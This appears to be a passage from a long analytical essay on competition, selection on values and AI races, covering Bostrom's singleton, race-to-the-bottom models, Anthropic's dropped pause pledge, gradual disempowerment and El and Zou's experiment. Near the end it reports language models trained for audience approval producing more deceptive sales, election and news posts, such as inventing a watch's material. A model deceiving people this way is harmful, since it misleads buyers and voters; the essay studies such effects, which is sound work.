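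Values may also change even when property is secure. To rule this out, the first eudaemonic agents would have to live forever without changing their preferences, or reproduce almost exclusively in ways that pass those preferences on undiluted. Suppose that in each 30-year generation, a tenth of the spenders' wealth goes to heirs who don't care for feasts, and nobody changes in the other direction. Even if the savers gained nothing from thrift, the share of wealth held by people who love feasts would halve in under 200 years.

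Finally, people who want eudaemonic agents to survive may each leave others to pay for it. Suppose a million people would each give 100 units of wealth to be sure that such agents will exist in the far future, and that each contribution of 10 units raises the chance by one in a million. A contributor pays 10 units for a benefit worth 0.0001 to them, so nobody contributes, even though each person would get a benefit worth 100 if everyone did.

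This free riding is a collective-action problem within the selection problem. The people who would have to contribute all want the same result, so a contract that binds only if enough others sign could work, as it could for the fish farms on the lake. But the contract only gets people who value eudaemonic agents to contribute what they were already willing to. It doesn't bind their rivals, who can still put everything into growth.

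### Preventing dangerous agents from arising

If secure property isn't enough, people could try to keep agents with more competitive preferences from appearing. Bostrom thinks an advanced society could deal with random errors that might produce such agents. It could encrypt the instructions of a self-copying machine so that almost any accidental change would destroy the machine. Digital minds could check their copies for errors, and parents could screen embryos for unwanted mutations.

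People also change as they learn, grow up and improve themselves, and screening at the start can't catch that. Bostrom suggests a *safety pact*, in which a person who plans to alter her own mind first gives someone she trusts the power to reverse the alteration if her earlier self would have disapproved of the result. An upload could give that power to a copy of herself.

Such a pact could help people who fear losing their values, but it doesn't constrain people who don't mind losing theirs. It could also undo improvements. If the altered person has found a real mistake in her old values, her unaltered copy may be unable to follow the reasoning and may take the discovery for damage.

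Complete prevention might require a static society that forbade individual experiments, enhancement and any reorganisation of social life. Bostrom considers such a society undesirable in itself. Since some people already have the preferences in question, he calls prevention a "non-starter" as the main defence. He still sees a use for narrow laws against clear dangers that are easy to avoid, such as powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

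### Changing what succeeds

The other option is to arrange society so that eudaemonic agents do well. Bostrom argues that laws and institutions always help decide who is fit, so this need not mean propping up the weak. For example, whether a talented pickpocket prospers or goes to prison depends on whether the city has police.

Not everyone would have to become eudaemonic, either. Humans benefit from thousands of other species that don't threaten them, and unconscious machines could be just as useful. Bostrom worries only about agents that would reduce the total room for eudaemonic ones.

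For that reason he prefers taxes to bans. In his scenario, uploads outsource their thinking to specialised modules, and a ban would forbid even the most productive outsourcing. Suppose outsourcing one task saves 2 units and outsourcing another saves 50. A tax of 10 per task would stop uploads from outsourcing the first task but not the second, and the proceeds could subsidise minds that do their own thinking.

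We can work out what such a tax would have to be in the country of savers and spenders. To keep the two communities' shares constant, the savers' wealth has to grow at 2 percent a year, like the spenders', instead of 3. The yearly levy on their wealth is therefore

1 − 1.02/1.03 ≈ 0.97 percent.

Savers who start the year with 100 have 103 at the end. The levy takes 1 and leaves them with 102. They lose a third of their return, the same fraction the spenders put into music and feasts.

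This figure assumes that the proceeds go to neither community, such as if the government spends them on sea walls. If it invested them at 3 percent instead, the fund would be as rich as all the savers together after 71 years, and whoever ran it would have replaced the savers as the country's rising power. If the government gives the money to the spenders, it can charge a lower rate, because the spenders' wealth then grows faster. The rate becomes 0.97 percent multiplied by the spenders' share of all wealth. When each community owns half, the rate is 0.49 percent, and the wealth of both grows at 2.5 percent.

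If the proceeds of the levy go to neither community, after a century the savers own 38 percent of what they would have had without it, even if they keep saving at the same rate. They would vote against such a law, so the government must be strong enough to impose it on them and stay that strong while they look for ways to avoid it.

The levy also stops only the selection that works through wealth. The Price equation splits a change in shares into selection and transmission. The levy can bring the selection term to zero, but it leaves the transmission term unchanged, so the spenders' children can still become thrifty.

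A government could give up less by reserving some resources and leaving the rest open to competition. For example, it could set aside a tenth of the land for people who love feasts and forbid its sale. This protects a fixed amount of resources rather than a share of the total, and the savers can grow as fast as they like everywhere else. But officials would have to tell who really loves feasts. If the land is good, people who don't care for feasts will hold one a year just to qualify, and after enough generations the reserve may belong to the descendants of those who pretended best. A subsidy for minds that do their own thinking has the same weakness.

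Any of these policies may fail if it stops at a border, because the wealth of savers in an untaxed country next door would keep growing at 3 percent. Those savers would eventually overtake everyone inside the border, as the outsiders overtake the league of countries.

This happens much faster if wealth can move. Suppose the two communities inside start with equal wealth and the territory outside starts with none. Suppose also that each year, after paying the levy, the savers send 1 percent of their remaining wealth across the border, where it earns the full 3 percent. The wealth outside then overtakes all the wealth inside after about 112 years.

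### One power at the highest level

Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution permanently, because selection returns between rival powers. A singleton can spend money on feasts without outside competitors growing faster than it does.

Even if a singleton had no outside rivals, an internal group could outgrow its government and overturn it. Bostrom therefore expects a stable singleton to need policies like those above, perhaps separate tax codes for eudaemonic and other agents, together with a ban on creating the most dangerous types of agent. A coalition that won a war over resources and then made its internal promises permanent would already be a kind of singleton, but creating one by agreement would avoid the war.

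Bostrom's examples of a possible singleton include a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers and a benevolent, overwhelmingly powerful machine. Even a moral code could qualify if nearly everyone held it and it provided for its own enforcement. A singleton might hardly disturb daily life. It could also permit experiments, because it would still be able to step in if one turned out badly.

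Stepping in later works only if the singleton can act faster than the experiment grows. A world parliament that took a year to pass a law would be far too late to stop a lineage of uploads that doubled every week.

Distance is another difficulty, since a government can't easily police colonies thousands of light years away. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require them to give their successors the same desire. The checks on successors would improve with technology, and the chance of a defection would approach zero.

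Each colony's chance of defecting would have to approach zero quickly. Suppose the number of colonies doubles every generation, starting with one that has a one in a million chance of defecting. If the chance per colony halves each generation, the expected number of defections stays at one in a million per generation, and over unlimited time some colony will defect. If the chance per colony falls by three quarters each generation, the expected total is only two in a million, even over unlimited time. A singleton could also delay distant colonisation until its checks were good enough, as Bostrom proposes, but it would lose whatever it could have done with the stars in the meantime.

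He thinks a singleton is more likely than it looks from current politics. People have cooperated on increasingly large scales over the long run of history. Better surveillance or lie detection might make agreement easier, and governments might decide after a series of catastrophes that a divided world is too dangerous.

A singleton could still be good, bad or neutral, as Bostrom acknowledges in *What is a singleton?* (2006). His paper on evolution ends by warning that a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. He also thinks that even if only a singleton could prevent the worst outcomes, what we should promote now is a separate question.

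### Three ways to choose a future

Assadi asks more broadly what would let humanity choose its future. In his "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future isn't bad by definition, but if the best possible future is many times better than a good one, competition could deprive us of most of what we might have had. The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this loss *value erosion*.

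Assadi finds three conditions that might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If nothing else could prevent it, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

For example, someone who puts these at 70, 60 and 50 percent should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 21 percent or more. The product is a lower bound because a world government might exist but fail to restrain competition. If there is also a 20 percent chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses control to AI systems, the bound falls to about 17 percent.

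Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, and he doesn't defend any particular estimates. If the three probabilities are equal, each must be below about 22 percent to bring the bound under 1 percent.

Human societies have grown from small bands to a global economy dominated by a few powers, which is some evidence that a *world government* could form, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Existing global bodies mostly lack the power to coerce. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building weapons, but it can't send troops.

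Conquest is another way a world government might form. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take some country from 15 percent to 95. If several countries accelerated together, none of them would gain that advantage. A world government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have governed for only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life.

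*Strong multilateral coordination* would avoid giving one body so much power. Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their first spots and moved to the next one every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. They also monitored the arrangement themselves.

The fishing example fits a lose-lose race better than selection on values, because all the fishers wanted fish and overfishing hurt them all. Assadi describes preventing an evolutionary future as a collective-action problem, which is right when everyone dislikes the direction of competition. But his definition includes the phrase "almost no one", which allows for a small group that likes the direction. That group has no reason to cooperate, so the others would have to force it to.

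Rivals who do want an agreement may still distrust each other. Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and co-workers that countries deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they break an environmental treaty. He also discusses "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce a bargain.

A 2015 programming contest showed how such machines could be rigged. Contestants had to write software that checked nuclear warheads and looked harmless, but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program let an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

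Coordination would be easier if people came to want the same things. Many political disagreements may rest on factual questions that better social science could settle. If there are moral facts that reason can discover, people might converge on them as they have converged on much of physics. Assadi considers both possible but is not confident of either. If everyone converged completely, including newcomers, there would also be no differences in values for selection to act on.

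*A strong defensive advantage* would let groups ignore their competitors. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, the foragers there didn't have to compete with the farmers who had taken over the mainland. Their protection was an accident of geography, and they couldn't preserve it once other people learned to cross the sea. The expansion of the universe may eventually provide a more reliable barrier, because in tens of billions of years it will cut groups of galaxies off from each other. A group would benefit only if it survived the competition until then with its values intact.

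Assadi measures the tractability of value erosion by how much the best achievable effort would lower its probability, and he suspects the reduction would be small. Anyone who expects competition to decide the future presumably thinks that leaders' decisions, including decisions to restrain competition, have little influence on history.

That is a reason for modesty, but it proves less than it may seem to, because Stone Age foragers couldn't stop the spread of farming without a means of coordinating across continents. People with better means might succeed, and Assadi himself warns against predicting from the past for this reason. In a footnote, he adds that multilateral coordination may be a more promising goal than world government.

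### Tyranny and stagnation

The strengths of a world government would also protect a bad one. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the rulers of a global totalitarian state would see no better way of life abroad and have no foreign ideas to borrow. They could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even keep them in power, because avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten the regime.

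At present, a country that ruins its economy loses ground to its neighbours. This selection between states works against some bad government, but also against some pleasures, such as feasts. A singleton would end the selection against both.

How much risk of tyranny is worth taking depends on how bad the alternatives are. Suppose, for illustration, that unchecked competition would achieve 40 percent of the value a perfect future could have, a good singleton 90 percent, and a stagnant tyranny nothing. Creating a singleton is then the better gamble if the chance of tyranny is below about 56 percent. If tyranny were instead as bad as a good singleton is good, the threshold would fall to about 28 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, and people who agree about how competition works may reasonably disagree about them.

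Carlsmith also fears top-down control, although he thinks some of it is probably necessary. Governments might have to forbid people from creating agents with expansionist values, or limit reproduction, military power, space colonisation and even technical progress. He compares this to Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. A civilisation that suppresses every possible competitor may also suppress successors it would have been proud of.

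He warns that people tend to compare competition with their favourite version of control, which they are unlikely to get. Even if they avoid tyranny, they might get something like a guild, which does its work badly and keeps out anyone who would do it better. They might also get one uniform culture in which nobody explores or learns very much.

Control on this scale may not be possible. Selection happens at many levels at once, among people, firms, ideas and governments, and it's unclear what it would mean to stop it at all of them. Anyone attempting such control would have to foresee internal conflicts and surprises from outside. They would also have to notice when people who have long used power as a means start to value it for its own sake. Carlsmith questions the common assumption that sufficiently advanced technology will let us shape the world however we like.

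A civilisation that had restrained itself would be at a disadvantage if it met aliens that hadn't, but Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that there may be nobody else within reach. The civilisation may also need similar controls for other reasons, for instance if cheap technology could destroy everything or if someone wanted to create suffering on purpose. Restraining expansionists would then take less extra effort, because many of the necessary controls would already exist.

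He concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint, at least on expansionist values, despite these risks. When a listener remarked that this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, he agreed that his view was not far from that.

### Too little selection

Hanson objects to restraint for a different reason. He thinks the modern world already has too little selection. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), he argues that humanity's great advantage is cultural evolution, in which people copy behaviour and more successful cultures replace others. A culture stays well adapted only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and in the culture itself. Otherwise it can't correct its course in time, like a driver with slow reflexes who takes bends too fast.

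Hanson says the conditions were good three centuries ago. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that resisted change, and the world's population took about a thousand years to double. War, famine and disease destroyed cultures that went wrong, and neighbouring cultures replaced them.

Today the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. The peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and these are merging into one culture shared by elites everywhere. Activists keep changing that culture for reasons that have little to do with survival. Cultures hardly ever die, because people are rich, healthy and mostly at peace. Hanson calls the result *cultural drift*. In terms of the Price equation, when selection is weak, most change comes from transmission, and that change need not be useful.

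Hanson worries about shared norms that nobody can change alone. He excludes anything that individuals or firms can easily vary themselves, such as technology and business methods, where innovation is faster than ever. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which he compared cultures to species. He argued that evolution between species contributes more to adaptation than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures.

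Falling birth rates are his best example. If couples have an average of 1.6 children but need two to replace themselves, a population shrinks by a fifth each generation, and only 11 percent is left after ten generations. This can happen without any action by a rival, so even a singleton couldn't preserve its values without people, or other minds, to hold them.

Hanson reports that insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group of one million would exceed eight billion after 260 years. He expects such groups to dominate the world within a few centuries, then grow rich and peaceful and begin to drift culturally themselves.

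His other examples are less convincing. He finds it believable that drift explains rising mental illness, overcomplicated law and excessive spending on education and medicine, but each has other plausible causes. A maladaptive change also isn't necessarily a change for the worse. Hanson thinks weaker selection may be returning us to the habits of foragers, with effects that include more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war. Many people would consider these the best features of the modern world.

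Hanson answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to survive. This is a good argument for staying above the minimum needed to survive, but it doesn't show that people must reproduce or grow as fast as they can, unless faster rivals will take what they have. A protected society could have two children per couple and still hold feasts.

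Hanson doesn't find the remedies attractive either. Splitting the world into many insular cultures would restore variety but would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. Bringing back poverty, war and disease would restore selection but would obviously harm people. In October 2026 Hanson wrote that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find a way to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

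Hanson now considers deliberately steering culture the most promising remedy. People would have to learn how to manage cultures, build more competent governments, and value adaptation more. He expects the last of these to be the hardest. Bostrom also wants someone to take control of cultural evolution, but he would change the conditions of success so that what we value can survive. Hanson would instead have us change our values to survive under the existing conditions. His plan would protect a lineage, but it might sacrifice the values that someone like the spenders wanted to protect.

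### Choosing among the options

The options differ in what they protect as well as in what they demand.

| Option | What it needs | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure property | Honest courts and no seizure of unclaimed resources | What people already own | Slower growth, changing heirs, free riding |
| Prevention | Control over every new mind, and nobody who already holds the feared values | The present range of values | Learning and growth produce new values, or society freezes |
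| Levy or subsidy | A power able to tax the faster group everywhere | Relative shares of wealth | Flight, evasion, other channels of selection |
| Reserved resources | A reliable test of who qualifies | A fixed amount | Pretenders, or seizure by those outside |
| Multilateral coordination | Trustworthy commitments from all important powers | Whatever nearly all of them want | Holdouts who prefer the competition |
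| Singleton | No outside rivals and no successful rebels | Whatever its rulers choose | Permanent tyranny, stagnation, decay |
| Defensive advantage | Favourable physics or technology, and patience until it arrives | Each group's way of life within its own territory | A new weapon, or a rival who claimed the territory first |

Reserving some resources seems to be the best option for people who want to keep a particular thing and don't mind if others grow richer. It does little for people who want most of the universe to contain happy minds, since a small reserve leaves nearly everything to others. They need to influence how resources are divided, which requires a levy or something like it that covers every serious competitor.

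How soon a society needs such strong measures depends on the speed of selection. If savers and spenders each own half of the country, putting off a levy for ten years reduces the spenders' share by 2.4 percentage points. They have time to try a weak policy, watch what happens and repeal it if it does harm. If some uploads doubled in number every week, the same caution could leave everyone else with almost nothing within a few months. People would have to set limits before the first fast-growing lineage appeared, when they had the least experience of how such limits work.

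## Which kind of problem is competition over AI?

Much of the writing on both harms grew out of worries about artificial intelligence. If several companies want to be first to build a very powerful AI, each may skip precautions to get ahead, and all of them may regret the result. AI may also shift influence away from people who refuse to do whatever it takes to win. To tell the two harms apart, we need to know what the competitors want, how dangerous they think the technology is, and who counts as a party to the competition.

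### Teams that skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is small, capability makes little difference to who wins, so teams gain a lot by reducing safety.

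A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards rivals. If e is 0, it doesn't care who succeeds. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all n teams choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

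se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With e and μ both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent.

This is a lose-lose race. Each team can expect a payoff of

s[1/n + (1 − 1/n)(1 − e)],

and since the part in brackets doesn't depend on s, every team would do better if all of them chose full safety. In the example with two teams, each expects 0.25 from the race and would expect 0.5 from an agreement.

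More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak gambles to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind gambles to stay ahead. More teams usually also raise the risk, but they can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

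Enmity can also remove a team's reason to sign an agreement. When everyone's capability is known, the leader always wins, so a team that is behind cares about the leader's safety only if it prefers the leader's success to a disaster. At an enmity of 1, it has no such preference, so it gains nothing from an agreement.

In the model all teams have the same enmity, so the race can't favour one team's values over another's. Suppose instead that there are two teams, one with an enmity of 0.5 and the other with an enmity of 1. Let μ be 1, and assume nobody knows any team's capability. In equilibrium the less hostile team chooses a safety level of about 0.78 and the more hostile team about 0.68, so the more hostile team wins about 60 percent of the time. Both teams would still prefer a race in which both took full precautions, so this race harms everyone and also selects for hostility.

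### More firms and more money

Thirteen years later, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of what the economists call doom but delays its AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

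When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for whoever builds it. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of being worth 100 to the winner and a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe worth −200 to every firm. The winner expects 60 − 80 = −20. But a firm that drops out while the others keep racing still bears the risk of catastrophe and expects −80. If it stays in as one of five equal firms, it expects 60/5 − 80 = −68. Each firm therefore keeps racing, although all of them would get 0 if nobody built AGI.

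The same cutoff applies when firms get more resources. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of doom when few firms are competing and raise it when many are. A likely reason is that firms that expect to gain from AGI have something to protect. Dziuda told her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that governments might therefore both limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, instead of simply taxing or restricting computing power.

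The economists also see a case for a cautious public project, which could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private rivals to slow down. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slower also encourages its rivals to slow down, because they have less reason to hurry. According to UChicago Harris, such a commitment can leave all the firms better off.

Ending the race wouldn't remove every reason to go too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates firms' impatience from the danger they impose on each other and from their contest for a prize. A monopolist would have no rival to beat, but it could still go too fast because it was impatient.

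### Would the firms rather slow down?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

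*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter urged the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. The paper also reports critics' warnings that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established firms.

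If the executives mean what they say, the leading firms are in a lose-lose race, even if their motives are selfish. The critics' objection is more serious because it brings in parties other than the leading firms. A new firm that hopes to overtake the leaders may prefer the race to rules that freeze everyone's position, unless it also thinks the danger is great enough to accept the rules.

Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how the answer depends on the danger. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, both firms prefer keeping pace with safety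 research to racing when the yearly risk is above

(1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose profits grow by 4 percent a year if both firms race, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. Racing then adds two percentage points a year to profit growth, so both firms prefer it unless the risk of disaster is above 2 percent a year. If the risk is 1 percent a year, they race, even though the chance of disaster within 20 years is about 18 percent. This isn't a lose-lose race between the firms, so an agreement between them wouldn't help. The harm falls on everyone else the disaster would hurt. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits, and note that firms that cared about wider losses would find pacing easier.

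The public might well vote for a slower pace. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. An AI agent found the survey. The results suggest that many people outside the firms would welcome an alternative, but they don't show what people would give up for it.

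At higher levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. At still higher levels, racing stops being an equilibrium. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most capable systems until they release them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Transparency therefore helps here, although knowledge made things worse in the older model. The results are compatible because teams in the older model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other, so knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to gamble. If teams can watch each other over time, a team that slows down can see whether its rival does too.

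But watching a rival isn't enough without trust. In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. If that fear is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Detection helps them stop together only once it is fast enough.

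### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

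The simplest explanation is pressure on behaviour. A month before the change, Amodei said he would prefer a mutual pause, and seven months after it he argued for slower development. His stated preference stayed the same while his company's policy changed. The exception for a company without a large lead also fits the 2013 model, in which a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure on developers in general, who risk losing customers to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing.

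Some evidence suggests that values changed too, depending on what the pledge meant. If Anthropic's leaders once thought developing AI without adequate safeguards was wrong in itself, they gave up part of what they valued. If they saw the pledge as a means to safety, they may have kept the same aim but decided that pausing while others continued would no longer serve it. They may also have changed their minds about the danger, which would involve neither competition nor values.

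None of this amounts to selection on values. To show that, we would have to compare companies and find that those which kept such pledges lost money, staff or customers because of it, while others grew. A company that drops a pledge to avoid such losses would not be counted among the losers, so selection could be strong and leave little evidence. A better test of Anthropic's values would be a verified offer from its rivals to pause together. If Anthropic accepted despite a real loss to itself, pressure would look like the right explanation. If it kept finding reasons to refuse, we might suspect that its aims had changed.

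### Value erosion

Intense competition pushes people to cut corners on safety when safety reduces performance. In *AI Governance* (2020), Dafoe argued that it can be expected to push them to sacrifice anything else they value that reduces performance, which he calls *value erosion*. He listed privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies as values that global economic competition may already be eroding. In the long run, he warned, countries, companies or AI systems with bad values could spread and lock those values in.

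Competition over AI can involve both pressure and selection. Under pressure, companies that give up privacy protections to keep up with their rivals may all wish they hadn't had to. Selection occurs if companies that care about privacy close and others take their customers, because influence then moves towards people who care less about it.

A reader objected that competition often rewards safety. Parents pay more for safe baby products, and car makers advertise their crash protection. Makers who left safety features out often did so because buyers didn't want them. Ford once offered seat belts for $27, and only 2 percent of buyers took them. The reader agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but thought the reason was that an unsafe AI endangers people who neither built it nor bought it. If it could kill only its developers and their customers, they would have a strong reason to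 make it safe.

Dafoe replied that by safety he meant the part that doesn't help anyone win, and that people may sacrifice even their own safety in a contest. Suppose two founders compete for a contract worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. In equilibrium, each gives up sleep and health that they value at 25, and nobody else is hurt. Each then expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25, but they could have expected nearly 50 each if both had made equal but tiny efforts.

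He added that fiercer competition makes some people drop out and the rest invest more in winning, much as the pacifist villages lost their land while the others formed militias.

The objection is right that value erosion has a limit. Competition protects a value if buyers share it, can tell who upholds it and have the money to pay for it. Competition often fails to protect privacy because few people can see what a company does with their data. AI may also leave buyers without the money to pay for the values they hold.

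### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control to AI without the sudden seizure of power found in most stories of AI catastrophe. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but these systems also need human work and thought to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output, and about 60 percent of output goes to labour.

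If AI systems do the work more cheaply than people, most people lose their wages, and with them their influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' work and goodwill less, so it has less reason to listen to them. Firms can use their growing profits to shape laws and public opinion so that they can replace more people, and each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

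Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich, like the spenders, but have less and less control over what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Even if people's incomes double, they can buy a third less than before if the price of what they need triples.

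The steps in the argument don't all describe the same kind of problem.

| Step | A race everyone loses? | Selection on values? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms give up human oversight to keep up with rivals | Yes, if every firm would rather keep it | No, if the firms' shares stay the same |
| Firms that refuse go out of business | Possibly, if the survivors also regret the change | Yes, if they refused because of their values |
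| Workers lose their wages and their influence | No, if the owners of AI systems prefer the result | No, because they lose influence for lack of useful labour |
| Ideas that AI systems copy easily crowd out others | Possibly | Yes, if they change what people with influence want |

The loss of wages is central to the argument, and it fits neither category very well. Workers lose their jobs whether they love music or money, so their values didn't cause the loss. But the loss can still change which values have influence, because people who own AI systems or shares in them may want different things from people who lived on wages. Broad ownership could prevent that change, as with Carlsmith's AI assistants.

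A treaty would therefore solve only part of the problem. If every firm agreed to keep human supervisors, that might end the race to remove oversight. But one supervisor could watch over machines that did the work of a thousand people, and the other 999 would still lose their wages. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

Selection also acts on culture. A creed that ruins its followers usually disappears with them, which limits how harmful a successful creed can be. If AI systems could sustain a creed without human followers, that limit would no longer apply. The closest example so far is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and some of this text entered the training data of later models. A few lines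 of instructions can now bring out similar behaviour in unrelated systems. The harm has been small, and developers usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour, so human choice still outweighs selection in this case.

A critical article, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress while people gradually lose power. This assumption needs a defence, because AI development depends on power stations, chip factories and governments that enforce contracts. If AI eroded the economy and the state badly enough, it could also damage what its own progress requires. That would rule out some of the more extreme scenarios, but relative disempowerment could happen without such a breakdown.

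### Training for applause

Experiments can test one small part of this story, which is what happens to an AI system when people train it to win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different life stories chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

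Afterwards, each trained model competed against its untrained version on new items, and another AI system checked their outputs for deception. The table gives results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | Deceptive texts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
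| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, the original description of a watch case didn't mention its material, and the trained model called it silicone. In another, a trained model turned a news report of at least 78 deaths into a post that gave the number as 80.

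El and Zou's headline figures, a 6.3 percent rise in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, sound more dramatic than the results in their table. The two figures come from different training methods, and the one that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent. Even the 14 percent rise amounts to about one more misleading pitch in every 300. The near tripling of false social media posts from Qwen is much harder to dismiss.

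The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by traits such as age, education and income, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased. On average, false election claims didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, which confirms that the training made its pitches more appealing. But they weren't told which claims were false, and they had no chance to buy the product and be disappointed.

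If all sellers used such training, the advantage would largely cancel out. A trained Llama wins about 56 percent of the time against an untrained one, but only half the time against an equally trained rival. Customers would hear slightly more lies, so they would lose in any case. If they also came to distrust all the sellers, the competition would look like a lose-lose race.

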